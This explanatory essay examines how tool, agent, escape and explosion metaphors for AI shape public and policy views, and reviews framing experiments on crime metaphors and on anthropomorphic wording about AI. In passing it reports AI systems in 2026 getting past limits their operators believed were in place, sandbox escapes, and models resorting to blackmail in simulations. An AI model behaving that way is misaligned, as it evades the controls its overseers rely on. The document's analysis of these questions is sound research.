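# How tool, agent and escape metaphors shape public and policy choices about AI safety

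## The main metaphors for advanced AI and what they imply

People often describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with something more familiar. Four comparisons recur in public argument about its dangers: AI is a tool, AI is an agent, AI can escape, and AI could explode in capability. They matter to policy because each implies a different view of where harm comes from, who should be held responsible for it, and what governments and companies should do.

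Suppose that an AI system under test at a company reaches a computer that it should not have reached. Four writers could report the event in one sentence each:

- Engineers misconfigured an AI tool, and it connected to an outside computer.
- An AI agent broke into an outside computer.
- An AI escaped from its test environment and got into an outside computer.
- An AI product failed and connected to an outside computer.

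Four sentences could describe the same log entries: engineers misconfigured a tool, an agent broke in, an AI escaped, or a product failed. If engineers misconfigured a tool, the cause is a wrong setting, whoever left it wrong is to blame, and the remedy is to correct it and check the other settings. If an agent broke in, the cause seems to be its own decision, the system itself looks guilty, and people start to ask how to give it better aims or watch it more closely. If an AI escaped, readers think of a barrier and whoever had the job of guarding it, and they want a stronger barrier. If a product failed, the manufacturer may owe a recall and compensation, and the remedy is a safety standard.

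Journalists and commentators used several of these wordings for real incidents in August and September 2026. Ruwitch (2026), in *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning* for the US broadcaster NPR, put "escapes" in quotation marks. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, blamed "evaluation flaws, not rogue models". The Irish Times (2026) used the headline *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* but blamed the designers in the summary.

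### Metaphor, frame, analogy and legal definition

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source. Here the target is AI, and the source may be a hammer, a burglar or a prisoner. An entailment is a conclusion about the target that the source suggests. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, call the source the "base" and the entailment a "candidate inference". Their example compares an electric circuit to a plumbing system.

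Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes how such inferences arise. A person matches the relations that the source and target share, then carries over to the target the rest of that system of relations from the source. In the escape metaphor, the software limits around a test correspond to a prison wall, the AI to the prisoner, a flaw in the limits to a gap in the wall, and the outside computer to the street. From the rest of the prison story, the person then infers that the AI wanted to get out and that it is no longer where it was held. Whether an AI system had anything like a wish to leave is an open question in any given case. The second inference is often wrong, since a program that sends commands to a distant computer usually keeps running where it was.

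Surface resemblance can make some analogies come to mind more easily than others. In an experiment that Gentner reports, Trench and Minervino (2015) gave people scenarios with the same underlying structure as popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked for a persuasive analogy. Seventy percent used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when the surface resemblance was low. An AI getting out of a locked laboratory resembles the plots of many films, which may be part of why headline writers so readily use the word "escape".

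Metaphors in a single sentence can have conflicting implications. *Metaphors for AI*, a post on the Making Science Public blog that surveys research on the subject, quotes Jack Stilgoe's reply to a headline in which the head of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could be on a dangerous path without guardrails. Stilgoe asked whether guardrails will help if the path is dangerous, or whether people should move to a different path.

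Many AI metaphors are also anthropomorphic, meaning they give human capacities or traits to something nonhuman. Writers who dislike such language find it hard to avoid. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) dismissed "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism and in the next sentence wrote of agents "evading containment".

A frame can include a metaphor but doesn't need one. Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular view of a problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. Entman illustrates this with an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average outcome, but only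 22 percent did when told that 400 people would die under that programme.

A literal analogy openly compares two things and claims that the same mechanism works in both. For example, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes restricting AI agents with techniques that already keep programs apart on an ordinary computer. An engineer can check item by item whether those techniques carry over, but nobody can check in that way whether an AI is a captive. The line between literal analogy and metaphor is not sharp, though. In *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of AI metaphors in policy, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably because people seem to process both in similar ways. He reserves "foundational metaphor" for a comparison so deeply embedded in policy that people may no longer notice it is one.

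A legal definition fixes what a rule covers, whatever the word may suggest elsewhere. Maas reads "frontier" as a metaphor that implies danger, opportunity and a wild space with little oversight. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The computing threshold is a proxy for danger, though, and can become a less accurate one as the technology changes, a problem that Maas calls "governance misspecification". California's legislators ordered a yearly review of the definition to keep it up to date.

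"Agent" is even less clearly defined. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviewed the literature and found no clear legal definition of agentic AI as of the end of 2025. Singapore's government framework gives a working definition of agentic AI as systems that plan across several steps towards set objectives "using AI agents", which leaves "agent" itself unexplained.

### Containment, control and recursive self-improvement

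Testing a metaphor requires a literal description to compare it with. Containment means the technical and physical limits on what an AI system can reach, such as networks, accounts and equipment. The usual method is a sandbox, a metaphor that has become a technical term. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes a sandboxed program as one that can access only part of the file system, can contact only addresses on an approved list, and has only the passwords and other credentials that someone has expressly granted it.

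Control means people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system, whether or not they contain it. An operator may be able to immediately stop a system that has open internet access, and keeping a system on a sealed network does not ensure that it will follow instructions.

Official definitions of *losing* control differ widely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). The 2026 International AI Safety Report reserves the phrase for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible (quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026). If a model ignored a stop command for an hour before staff unplugged the server, that may well count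 as a loss of control under the European wording, but it would not under the report's. California requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury but does not define the term.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even people who write about the subject at length rarely state what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and say it comes in degrees and depends on who has it and at what level. They argue that people can lose control of something they care about without any AI gaining it. For example, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence can no longer do its work. This is a fair warning against considering only control of AI systems. Still, that narrower sense is more useful for comparing metaphors, since tool, agent and escape all describe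 the system.

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process that can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing equipment together, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. It rejects the image the phrase calls up, of a single program rewriting its own code. An increase in AI's share of research work does not by itself show that recursive self-improvement is happening.

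Writers also set different thresholds for this term. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, which the company said it had not reached. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a related idea, "self-sustaining acceleration", as the point at which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

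### What tool, agent, escape and explosion entail

The entailments below are the conclusions that each source readily suggests. A careful speaker can use any of the four words without drawing them.

| Metaphor | What causes harm | Who is responsible | Remedy that comes to mind | What drops out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A defect, a wrong setting, or a careless or malicious user | The user or the maker | Instructions, testing, repair, rules on use | Steps the system selects for itself during a task; values in its design |
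| Agent | The system's own aims and decisions | The system, or the person it acts for | Better aims, incentives, supervision | The access, passwords and tasks that people gave it |
| Escape | A captive that wants to leave, and a gap in the wall | The captive and the guard | Stronger walls, closer guarding, recapture | Connections that people left open; harm inside the limits; where the software is actually running |
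| Explosion | A reaction that feeds itself once somebody lights it | Whoever lit it, and afterwards nobody | Never light it, or stop short of the critical point | The labour, chips and electricity that each round needs; growth that slows or stalls; chances to step in midway |

Calling AI a "tool" implies that a person is to blame for any harm, but leaves open which person. If a sound hammer breaks a window, people blame whoever swung it; if the head flies off, they blame the maker. Some ethicists value the word because a person is responsible in either case. Making Science Public summarises a 2025 paper on radiology by Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch, who argue that "assistant" and "ally" shift responsibility away from the radiologist and that "tool" keeps it there. A critic quoted in Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* calls "tool" "perhaps the most insidious metaphor",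 because it implies neutrality and so hides the values in the system. The metaphor is also misleading about safety, because a hammer never selects its next step and some AI systems can. To avoid this problem, some researchers propose changing the design rather than the wording, by building only systems that behave like tools.

The metaphor of AI as an "agent" combines two comparisons. Comparing the system to a person with purposes of their own makes it seem to blame for what it does, while comparing it to an estate agent, who acts for a client, shifts the blame to the client. The word also has a literal use, for software that carries out a task over many steps by operating other programs. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI as setting goals whenever its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, without claiming that it is conscious.

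Several recent papers object to describing AI systems in human terms. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that regulators who define these systems as reasoning and deciding will try to govern their "judgement calls" when they should be governing code, access permissions and connections. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that psychological vocabulary encourages organisations to trust a system as if it had settled values, when its dispositions depend on the prompt. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends terms for specific capacities that a system has been shown to have. *Mind The Gap* is right to direct regulators to permissions, but it goes too far in calling an agent's behaviour "strictly bounded" by its instructions, permissions and surrounding software. Written instructions don't prevent a system from acting against them, and in 2026 several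 AI systems got past limits that their operators believed were in place.

Computer-security specialists use "escape" as a technical term. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* warns that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection if a "skill", a small add-on for an agent, can escape into unrestricted use of the computer's command line. In a newspaper, the same word suggests that the AI wants freedom, which specialists don't mean. It also suggests that harm begins when the system breaks out, although an AI system can do plenty of damage with access that people gave it on purpose.

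The "explosion" metaphor goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow once machines could design better machines. Comparing the process to dynamite suggests that it would happen in an instant, with no time to act. A nuclear chain reaction is a closer comparison because it grows only above a threshold, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process in roughly this way.

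### Maas's survey of 55 analogies

Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including tool and agent, and sorted them into five groups by the aspect of AI each one describes.

| Group | Aspect of AI | Examples | What one example stresses to policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Product, black box, brain, alien | Product: purchasing rules and product safety |
| Operation | How AI works | Agent, optimisation process, pattern-matcher | Agent: goals, incentives, conflicts between agent and principal |
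| Relation | How people relate to AI | Tool, animal, slave, frontier | Tool: reliability and engineering |
| Function | How people use AI | Companion, judge, weapon, electricity | Weapon: the laws of war, proliferation, terror attacks |
| Impact | Side effects of AI | Pollutant, usurper of human decisions, source of catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk: whether to pause or halt progress towards advanced AI |

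Tool and agent fall into different groups, so they are not strictly alternatives. A system might work like an agent while its owner sees it as a tool. Escape and explosion are not on the list, probably because they are events and the list names things that AI might be. Making Science Public found no detailed study of "agent" as a metaphor, or of safety terms such as "guardrails" and "alignment".

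Maas traces the influence of metaphors through five stages of a technology's development, including invention, academic study and the setting of the regulatory agenda. Metaphors can affect invention by attracting engineers and money; the phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped sustain work on electric vehicles in the early 2000s. They also affect which academic disciplines study a technology's impacts, since a definition attracts some and not others. They help set the regulatory agenda too. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines benefited from stressing the visceral injuries these weapons cause, an approach that has worked less well against "killer robots".

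In the fourth stage, policymaking, a frame makes some problems and policy options more prominent than others. If AI is seen as a product, product-safety law seems to fit. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, which summarizes Maas's argument, points out that this can draw attention away from risks during development and from harms to fundamental rights. Finally, legislators and courts extend old rules to new cases by analogy. Making Science Public quotes Michiel Smit on copyright: if AI is a brain, then training is learning, and copyright holders cannot object to it; if AI is a mere tool, like a paintbrush or a camera, then copyright should protect what it produces. Both conclusions favor AI companies and their customers, who could use the brain metaphor in one lawsuit and the tool metaphor in another.

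Maas supports the five stages largely with historical examples, which can more easily show that a metaphor and a policy occurred together than that one led to the other. Maas does not rank the 55 metaphors. In Maas's view, a metaphor cannot be "wrong", only more tenuous and "more or less suitable" for a given set of values or a regulatory purpose. "Product" may help an official writing rules for talking toys but mislead one writing rules for research laboratories. Maas therefore suggests asking which features a metaphor highlights, which it obscures, what other metaphors were available and what each would mean for regulation. This approach is reasonable for a metaphor as a whole, but a metaphor can also imply factual claims that may be false, such as "the AI is no longer on the company's servers".

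### Two separate questions

One question about these metaphors is whether people who read that an AI "escaped" judge the danger greater, or want stricter rules, than people who read the same facts in other words. Researchers study this through experiments and surveys. A wording experiment changes the description and keeps the facts the same. A message test gives groups different facts, arguments or emotional tones, so researchers cannot attribute a difference in the answers to wording alone. Close reading of news stories will not settle the question either, because, as Entman warned, the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience.

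The other question is whether a metaphor leads to correct conclusions. Gentner says analogy doesn't guarantee this, and gives three tests: an inference must fit the mapping, it must not contradict what people already know about the target, and, where there is a practical goal, it should bear on that goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using analogies to suggest ideas from using them to justify ideas, though it allows that the two are not entirely separable. Opinion polls can't settle whether a metaphor is accurate about, for example, where the software went, because its effect on readers doesn't show whether it is correct. That requires engineering records and argument.

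## Experiments on metaphor and policy outside AI

Well before anyone tested descriptions of AI this way, psychologists were testing whether a metaphor changes what people want done about a problem. The best-known experiments are about crime and change almost nothing but the wording. Several teams have repeated them, with conflicting results.

### The beast and virus experiments

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) began by asking 28 people how a city should deal with a literal wild beast or a literal virus. People wanted to hunt the beast down and kill or cage it. For the virus, they wanted to find its source, stop it spreading and teach residents how to protect themselves. The psychologists predicted that people would think about crime in the same two ways if a text compared crime to a beast or a virus.

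In the first experiment, 485 students at two Californian universities read a short report about a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other half read that crime was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both groups saw the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students then wrote in their own words what Addison should do. Two coders, working blind, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher penalties, more jails) and reform (looking for root causes, fixing the economy, improving schools). Enforcement made up 74 percent of the answers in the beast group and 56 percent in the virus group.

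The second experiment varied only one word. Online, 253 Americans read either "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison" or the same sentence with "virus", followed by an identical report. Enforcement was the proposal of 71 percent of the beast group and 54 percent of the virus group. Nearly a third of participants had just asked for more police, which is ambiguous because police officers can prevent crime as well as punish it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had also asked what a police officer's role in Addison was. When they used those replies to sort the ambiguous answers, the shares proposing enforcement fell to 59 and 37 percent.

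Thibodeau and Boroditsky also tested whether the word "beast" could influence people just by making them think of hunting and cages, whatever it described. They asked a third set of participants for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" and then showed them a report with neither word in it. The share of responses favoring enforcement was 64 percent in one group and 65 percent in the other. The word alone had no effect, so readers apparently have to apply it to crime for it to influence them. This fits Gentner's account of analogy, in which people carry a system of relations over from the source to the target.

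In the last two experiments, people instead chose which of four topics they would investigate before advising the city. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40 percent of the beast group and 22 percent of the virus group chose the police or the prisons over schools or the economy. When it was in the last sentence, the figures were 31 and 36 percent, which is no reliable difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret whatever follows it. For example, "defense systems" means something different for a city under attack by an animal than for a city with an infection. This is plausible, but they did not test whether a late metaphor changes the solutions people propose.

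When asked to pick out the most influential part of the crime report, only 3 to 15 percent of readers chose the metaphor, depending on the experiment. Most chose the crime statistics, which were the same for everyone. This could mean that metaphors work without people noticing, or that people prefer to look rational in front of an experimenter. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) therefore tested memory in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* by asking people to fill in the missing metaphor. About half could not. Those who had forgotten the metaphor chose policies that matched it about as often (56 percent) as those who remembered it (54 percent).

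The 2013 experiments also gave people a list of policies instead of an open question, since voters usually choose among proposals that other people have written. Across three experiments with 939 people, 42 percent of those who read the beast metaphor put an enforcement policy first, compared with 31 percent of those who read the virus metaphor. The metaphor seemed to affect which policy people thought best, as well as which one came to mind first.

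Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that in two of their 2011 experiments, the metaphor shifted the share of answers favoring enforcement by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans and other participants differed by only about 8 points.

### The dispute over replication

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) pointed out in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* that nobody had compared the two metaphors with a plain description, or asked people for their views before they read the text. They also noted that the "one-word" report contained other phrases, such as "in good shape" and "succumbed to", that could support either metaphor.

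They ran four experiments to fill these gaps. Participants read that crime was a beast, a virus or a "problem", and about half of them saw a version without the supporting phrases. They then ranked five policies: street patrols, longer prison sentences, school reform, welfare and jobs, and neighbourhood watch programmes. Each person's score, from 0 to 2, was the number of enforcement policies in their top two choices. The first experiment had 253 Dutch participants; the others had 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans.

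The metaphor made no significant difference in any of the four experiments, with or without the supporting phrases. In the largest, the average score was 1.10 for "problem", 1.05 for "beast" and 1.09 for "virus". Reading about crime seemed to have more effect than the metaphor did. In the two experiments that also asked for people's views before they read the text, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, whichever word the text used. Some of that rise may come from the questions, because the first was about the country's top ten cities and the second was about a single city with soaring crime.

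The first three of these experiments were too small to be conclusive. Steen and colleagues calculated that each had less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small effect. They needed at least 967 people for a good chance, so they ran the fourth.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that people had come to understand one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. In 2011, 35 raters had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (entirely reform) to 100 (entirely enforcement), and both teams had counted it as enforcement. In 2014, 242 new raters placed it at 37, on the reform side. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran a new experiment with 526 people and pooled the results with those of the 350 people in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment who had read the original beast or virus text. With neighbourhood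 watch counted as enforcement, virus readers appeared to favour enforcement more than beast readers did, the reverse of the prediction. When it was counted as reform instead, 34.0 percent of beast readers and 29.6 percent of virus readers chose enforcement.

The new ratings are a fair reason to recode the answers, but a result that changes direction with the classification of one policy, neighbourhood watch, is fragile. That policy accounted for most of the difference, as 20 percent of beast readers chose it, compared with 32 percent of virus readers. Welfare and jobs, which is also a reform policy, showed the opposite pattern, chosen by 24 percent of beast readers and 18 percent of virus readers. The statistical evidence is also weak. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a significant effect from a model that accounts for age, sex and politics. A plain test on the same counts gives a p-value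 of about 0.16, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about one time in six if the wording made no difference. The effect their model estimates for men is close to zero, although the difference between men and women was not significant.

They also ran a test without the ambiguous policy, in which 521 people chose between street patrols and school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 percent of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4 percent of those who read the virus metaphor. Their reported p-value of 0.039 comes from testing whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

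Thibodeau and Boroditsky object more strongly to the "neutral" description. When they asked 248 people how severe each wording made crime seem, "problem" scored 58 out of 100, "beast" 80 and "virus" 78. Replacing a metaphor with a plain word therefore tends to make the text milder as well as less metaphorical. Anyone who compares "the AI escaped" with a blander phrase has the same difficulty.

Their new data also weaken the comparison with party politics. Republicans were now 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than other participants to choose enforcement, while the metaphor made a difference of 5 to 7 points.

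Christmann and Göhring (2016) asked 115 German students and graduates the original open question, and reported a successful replication in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. Among people whose answers clearly favoured one approach, 43 percent of those who read the beast metaphor and 24 percent of those who read the virus metaphor proposed enforcement. But this comparison excluded 30 answers that mixed the two approaches equally. The p-value was 0.034 on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would double it. When the researchers included the mixed answers and counted them as the 2011 study had, the difference was no longer significant.

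Another pair of experiments, with 354 and 361 participants, tested whether a text influences readers more when it contains more metaphor. Some participants read a crime report with one sentence describing crime as a beast or a virus, and others read versions with increasing amounts of this language. The results gave the idea limited support. After the researchers adjusted for political affiliation, ratings leaned towards policies that fitted the metaphor in one experiment and towards policies that did not fit it in the other.

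| Experiment | Enforcement, beast readers | Enforcement, virus readers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, several metaphorical words (2011) | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| Open question, one metaphorical word (2011) | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| Policies from a list, three experiments (2013) | 42% | 31% | 11 |
| Policies from a list, largest Dutch-led experiment, original coding (2014) | 53% | 55% | −2 |
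| Policies from a list, pooled data, new coding (2015) | 34% | 30% | 4 |
| Choice of two policies (2015) | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Open question in German, mixed answers dropped (2016) | 43% | 24% | 19 |

The "beast" and "virus" metaphors probably do lead people to give different answers, but the difference is much smaller than the first experiments suggested. In the large samples from 2014 onwards, the gap is at most 8 points and could still be due to chance. An open question may detect the effect better than a list, because a list reminds people of policies they would not have thought of. The German study used an open question and found a wide gap, but its sample was too small to settle this. None of the experiments shows that either metaphor changes people's answers compared with a plain description.

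### Effect sizes across many experiments

To find out how much metaphors matter in general, researchers combine many experiments in a meta-analysis, which requires a common unit. The usual unit is the effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. Suppose people rate their support for a law from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If a metaphor raises the average by 5 points, d is 0.2, which by convention is considered small.

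A 2019 meta-analysis combined 91 experiments on political subjects, with 34,783 participants. Each experiment compared a metaphorical text with a non-metaphorical one. On average, the metaphor moved people slightly in the direction it implied (d = 0.11, margin of error 0.07 to 0.14). *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on wording, lists this result beside two other meta-analyses of metaphor. They also found small average effects, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.09, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.14 and 0.18.

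The average of 0.11 covers two kinds of experiment. In 55 of the 91, the researchers changed metaphorical words, for example by describing politics with "battle" and "attack". The average effect was only 0.04. In the other 36, the whole text treated the subject as if it were something else, with or without metaphorical words. For example, a news story might cover an election as a military campaign by concentrating on the candidates' tactics. The average effect of these "concept" frames was 0.22. But a story about tactics contains different information from a story about policies. Many of these experiments are therefore closer to message tests than to wording experiments, and their larger effect is not necessarily due to metaphor.

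A simple model converts these numbers into percentages of support. Assume that people's leanings towards a law follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, that a person supports the law if their leaning is above a fixed point, and that exactly half of those who read the plain text support it. If a metaphor raises everyone's leaning by d standard deviations, support rises from 50 percent to the share of a standard normal curve that lies below d.

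| Type of metaphor | d | Support, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical words | 0.04 | 51.6% |
| All experiments | 0.11 | 54.4% |
| Metaphorical concepts | 0.22 | 58.7% |

The gain is smaller when opinion is more lopsided. If support starts at 10 percent, a d of 0.11 raises it only to about 12 percent. A shift of one or two points could still decide a close vote, but an ordinary experiment cannot reliably detect it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.04, researchers would need almost 10,000 people in each group. Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, with 1,026 people in six groups, could not have ruled out an effect of that size.

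On the same model, the 74 and 56 percent in the first crime experiment are nearly half a standard deviation apart, several times the general average. That gap is not directly comparable with the average, because the crime study compared two metaphors with each other, and metaphors that push readers in opposite directions can produce a wider gap than either would against plain text. The meta-analysis excluded the 2011 study because it had no non-metaphorical condition. Steen and colleagues' four experiments had one and are among the 91. The average therefore includes the best-known failure to find the crime effect but not the original success, though one more study among 91 would have changed it little.

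Effects also varied by type of question. Effects on beliefs, such as how threatening something is or who is to blame for it, averaged 0.29, while effects on attitudes, which include policy preferences, averaged 0.10. The researchers found no significant effect on intentions to act, though only ten experiments had measured them. The contrast is sharper for metaphorical words alone, at 0.27 for beliefs and 0.03 for attitudes, although the 0.27 rests on 16 experiments and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.48. Even so, evidence that a metaphor makes a danger seem greater is not enough to show that it also raises support for regulation.

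Even these small averages may be too high, because journals tend to prefer striking results. Checks for this publication bias had mixed results. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which is a common sign of bias. Journal articles averaged 0.13 and other sources, such as dissertations, only 0.05, although that difference fell just short of significance. But a method for estimating the number of missing studies suggested only one, and adding it left the average at 0.11. The pattern of p-values also gave no sign that researchers had manipulated their data until a result became significant.

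The results also varied between experiments much more than chance would produce, so the average of 0.11 could reflect many metaphors with no effect and a few with a considerable effect.

### When metaphors have more effect, no effect or the opposite effect

Flusberg and colleagues, who include Thibodeau, conclude that a metaphor works best when people know its source well, when it fits the subject closely and when it comes early in the text. One of the older meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.42 in studies where a single new metaphor appeared early in a message about a familiar subject. That is far above every other average, so it needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

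Their review also recommends extending a metaphor through the text and into the choices people face. In one set of experiments, participants read about deadlock in the US Congress as either a battle or a piece of theatre, then chose between two remedies. When the remedies continued the metaphor ("bring a truce to the war" or "close the curtain on the saga"), the one that matched the text had an advantage of 13.4 percent, compared with 7.8 percent when the remedies were in plain language. Some of that difference may just come from people matching similar words. The weak results from the longer beast and virus texts are another reason to doubt that extending a metaphor makes it more effective.

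Strong prior opinions can cancel a metaphor's effect. In the 2013 crime experiments, the beast metaphor made Democrats and independents 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement but made Republicans 3 points less likely. The sample included only 155 Republicans, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant until Thibodeau and Boroditsky added their 2011 data. They suggest that Republicans already had firm views on crime, and that Democrats might be just as hard to sway on an issue where their own views are firm.

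Experience of a risk may have a similar effect. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* (2023), by researchers at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, tested war and disease metaphors for telephone and internet fraud in China. In the first experiment, 547 people read either a fairly long message with many metaphorical expressions or a literal version. In the second, 604 people read either a short message with one metaphorical word or a literal version. The war metaphor made the fraud seem more severe, but only in the short message and only to people who had no experience of such fraud, either personally or through family or close friends. The researchers had predicted much broader effects, with both metaphors also raising several other measures, including support for government policy. The result also conflicts with the advice to extend a metaphor, although the short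 and long messages differed in more than their number of metaphors.

The introduction to *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* describes several other studies of risk with clearer results. People who read about a hurricane as an antagonist forecast more deaths and more destroyed homes than people who read a literal description. Comparing influenza to a wild animal, a weed or an invading army made people more willing to get a flu shot. Students who read about plagiarism as a disease judged it more serious and supported policies against it more strongly, so perceived danger and support for rules can rise together. War metaphors for climate change increased people's sense of urgency and willingness to act, compared with both a race metaphor and literal wording. Each metaphor compares its subject to something people already fear or want to fight, and seems to pass some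 of that feeling on to the subject.

A frightening metaphor can also backfire. Flusberg and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a far-right message against immigration made readers more favourable to immigration when it used violent and dehumanising metaphors, such as "a plague of immigrants". Readers may resist a comparison that seems extreme, or turn against whoever makes it. The evidence on how metaphors affect a speaker's credibility is mixed, and the effect may depend on how well the comparison fits.

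Most of these experiments took place in a laboratory or online, and participants often answered questions right after reading the text. Some framing effects fade quickly and others last for weeks, but Flusberg and colleagues found no systematic research on which ones endure.

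## Experiments that change only how AI is described

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used matched texts to test whether people judge a program differently if they read that it "thinks" or "decides". They found almost no sign of an effect, although critics of human-like language about AI have long assumed there is one. Several experiments on blame suggest that such language does have an effect, though they addressed different questions about different kinds of machine.

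### Matched texts about AI

Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no computer science background through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. The researchers kept the 815 people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

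Four groups read neutral, explanatory articles. Two groups read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two read about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Each subject had an anthropomorphic version and a plain one. The researchers replaced verbs associated with people, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also changed who was acting, so that "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is being used to produce content". This second edit is close to the difference between describing AI as an agent and as a tool.

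A fifth group of 97 people read unedited excerpts about the dangers of AI, including some from a paper on catastrophic risks and a report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. This group served as a check that a single reading could change people's answers at all. Without it, a finding of no effect might only mean that the questions weren't sensitive enough to detect a change.

Participants completed 13 measures. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies. They also rated their agreement with statements about humans losing control of AI, how much testing can do to make AI safe, and whether AI is good or bad for society. The other measures were about AI replacing doctors, teachers and other people.

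### The Bayes factor

An ordinary significance test can give grounds for rejecting "no effect", but it cannot support it. A high p-value may mean that the wording made no difference or that the sample was too small to show one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

BF01 = p(data | no effect) / p(data | some effect)

A BF01 of 5 means the data are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has some effect. The inverse, BF10, measures support for an effect. The researchers treated values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

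To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers have to specify what "some effect" means. Hou and colleagues assumed that possible effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the width of the answer scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. The hypothesis of an effect therefore spreads probability over a wide range of results, while the hypothesis of no effect concentrates it near zero.

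For loss of control, the anthropomorphic and plain versions differed by about 0.03 points, averaged over both technologies. The Bayes factor in favor of no effect (BF01) was 7.14. If an effect and no effect were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of no effect is now about 88 percent (7.14 divided by 8.14).

The table gives the main results. The middle column compares the two wordings, and the last column compares the danger group's answers before and after reading.

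| Measure | Anthropomorphic or plain wording | Text on AI's dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.7 for no effect | 4.8 for no change |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 6.4 for no effect | 3.3 for no change |
| Responsibility of the AI | 7.3 for no effect | Inconclusive |
| Loss of human control | 7.1 for no effect | Inconclusive |
| AI replacing people (six questions combined) | 9.2 for no effect | 7.0 for no change |
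| Effectiveness of safety testing | 8.0 for no effect | 37 for a change |
| Impact on society | 8.2 for no effect | 147,324 for a change |

The evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, whether people think AI will match human teachers. People who read about AI's dangers became much more negative about its impact on society and lost some confidence in safety testing.

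### How far the null result reaches

The results for the danger text show that the study could detect a change on two subjects, safety testing and social impact. They don't show this for responsibility, where even pages of warnings barely changed the rankings of users and developers. A forced ranking of three parties is a coarse measure, because a person can blame the AI somewhat more without moving it up a place.

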